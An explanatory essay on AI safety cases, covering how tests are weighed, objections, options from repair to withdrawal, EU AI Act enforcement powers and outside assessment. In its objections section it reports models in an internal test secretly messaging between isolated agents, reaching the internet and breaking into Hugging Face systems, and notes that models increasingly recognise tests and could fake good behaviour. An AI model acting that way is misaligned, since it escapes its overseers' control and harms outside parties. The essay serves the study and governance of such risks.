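A test can be accurate and still confirm little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without the skill being tested fails 95% of the time, while a model with the skill fails 60% of the time because the test is awkward or the model does not try. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, a failed test raises the probability that the model lacks the skill only from 50% to 61%. A skilled model would almost always pass a better test.

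The review supports publishing safety cases, because the outside reviewers could identify the exact steps they rejected. It also shows that a company can write down the weaknesses of its case and still accept the conclusion.

### Objections and replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, whereas people doing traditional hazard analysis start by looking for ways it could cause harm. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that those who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the work as paperwork.

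The best way to reduce bias in reviewing a safety case is to give people the specific job of finding its weaknesses. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend estimating the residual risk and identifying the weakest parts before reading the company's own assessment. Paying a red team only for successful attacks has a similar effect. However, reviewers still mostly work with evidence that the company chose to collect.

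Unknown risks are a harder problem because a company cannot measure its safeguards on a route to misuse that nobody has listed. The whole safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends on the claim that novices on one route are the only serious danger. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier systems are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

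An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how a safety case can miss a danger. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models used a service for storing software packages to pass messages between agents that the company meant to keep apart. They also reached the internet through that service and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had misused the models, so even a perfect safety case against misuse would not have covered this incident. Companies can monitor for surprises and reopen the safety case after a near miss, but they still can't quantify dangers they have not thought of.

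A neat calculation can also create false confidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of AI safety cases, cites research on "probative blindness", in which safety work raises people's confidence but reveals little about the actual danger. The figure of 0.02 in the example above could easily have that effect if a company published it without its range. Clymer and colleagues answer that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They are probably right, because executives who decide without a model also rely on guesses about attackers, and nobody can inspect those guesses.

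Finally, the evidence in a safety case goes out of date. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues cited research suggesting that language models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Since then, newer models have become much better at recognising tests. That part of the case also rests on a second argument, that a model with bad goals would have little reason to help novices in particular, but a company would now have to redo the research. A dynamic case should therefore include dates for rechecking its assumptions as well as its numbers.

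The objections are strong reasons not to use a safety case as a certificate, but much weaker reasons not to use one to find the weakest part of the argument. In the worked example, that was the least tested estimate.

### Repair, restrict, withdraw or drop

When a measure performs badly, the right response depends on why it failed and how long a fix would take.

| Finding | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
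| The provider knows the fault and can test a fix | Repair | Retrain a filter to block a new jailbreak |
| The measure reached people as planned, but harm did not fall | Replace | Swap a notice that users ignore for a check before the action |
| The risk is above the limit and a fix will take too long | Restrict | Limit a function to vetted users until a new filter passes its tests |
| No available measure brings the risk below the limit | Withdraw | Take the function offline |
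| The measure has almost no effect, or its burden outweighs its benefit | Drop | Remove a pop-up warning |

A company that has no better safeguard can restrict access to lower the risk temporarily. Suppose the pass rate in the worked example jumps to 20%, raising the risk to 0.08 events a year. If the company admits only verified users and attempts fall from 1,000 to 300 a year, the risk falls to 0.024, which is back under the limit. The company would have to confirm that the remaining attackers are no more skilled than the ones it shut out.

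Withdrawing a model is the strongest response, but a provider cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. It therefore needs a wider safety margin before publishing a model's weights than before offering a model it can switch off.

Providers should be as willing to drop measures as to add them, because useless ones annoy users and take staff away from better work. Before dropping a measure, they need to distinguish a small effect from an uncertain one. If a study shows that a warning changes harm by somewhere between −2% and +1%, the warning is close to useless. If the range is −40% to +30%, the study was too small to show whether the warning reduces harm or increases it.

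A measure can also look useless because another one catches the same cases. If two filters block the same 90% of dangerous requests, switching off one makes no difference, but switching off both lets all of those requests through. A provider should have a red team test the removal first, and then remove one filter at a time.

A measure that works may still be worth dropping if it burdens users too much. Suppose a pop-up warning would cut attempts in the worked example by 1%, preventing one severe event every 5,000 years. If the warning takes 100 million users two seconds each a month, they lose about 667,000 hours a year, or 3.3 billion hours for each event prevented. Even if that event would kill 1,000 people, users would spend nearly five human lifetimes waiting for each life saved. Waiting is much less bad than dying, but the same effort could surely do more elsewhere. This reasoning doesn't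 justify dropping account checks, because without them the risk would rise from 0.02 to 0.05 events a year and exceed the limit.

### The European Commission's powers

A provider may not want to restrict or withdraw a profitable model, so regulators need some way to make it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to do this for general-purpose AI models under three articles of the AI Act:

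- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information from the provider.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself, for example if the information it received was insufficient.
- Under Article 93, it can request corrective measures, which range from compliance steps and risk mitigation to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that companies can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

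The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes earlier supervision as very cooperative and interprets the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. The Office has also opened channels for complainants, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, who could supply evidence that providers would not volunteer.

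According to Uuk, the Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents also covered reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. This is sensible to ask about a safety case, because a company that loses one support for its argument has to strengthen another. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. Monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but OpenAI released the model anyway, treating alignment as the main safeguard and promising to accept no further loss of monitorability.

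So far, the Commission is known mostly to have asked questions. In an open letter to the European Council, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urge EU leaders to make sure that evaluations follow, along with fines and removal from the market if necessary. Asking first is reasonable when the Commission has had these powers for only four months. But a written answer is weaker evidence than a test, and the Commission will eventually have to use Article 92 if it wants to know whether the answers are right.

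### Who should judge the evidence

The company knows its product best but also has the most to gain from a favourable verdict. Outsiders can be impartial, but they don't see the evidence. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers the UK institute's expertise but says the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers. The institute also depends on developers' cooperation. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give it access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

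One response is to place outside assessors inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. A paper from the research group behind GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* argues that such arrangements allow deeper assessment of risks that depend on a company's internal systems. The weakness is that OpenAI set up the pilot and could presumably end it. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would let the regulator observe them directly.

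Access alone will not settle every dispute, because some steps in a safety case are value judgements. Martino Lena gives the example of a model that refuses a task in a test of dangerous abilities. OpenAI counted such refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. That choice is defensible because it errs towards overestimating the danger, but OpenAI could not have avoided making it by measuring better. Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of where such choices arise, so that companies have to explain them and outsiders can compare the explanations.

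It is probably most sensible for a public authority to set the limit, the company to write the case, and outsiders with access to check the claims that most affect the result. The outsiders need not repeat all the tests. Suppose the company in the worked example reports that 50 of 1,000 test attempts succeeded, and an outside assessor rereads a random 100 of the 950 that it scored as blocked. If four of those gave the attacker useful help, the true success rate is probably around 9%, above the limit of 7.5%. With a sample of only 100, the rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 14%, so the assessor should reread the other 850 before anyone withdraws the product.
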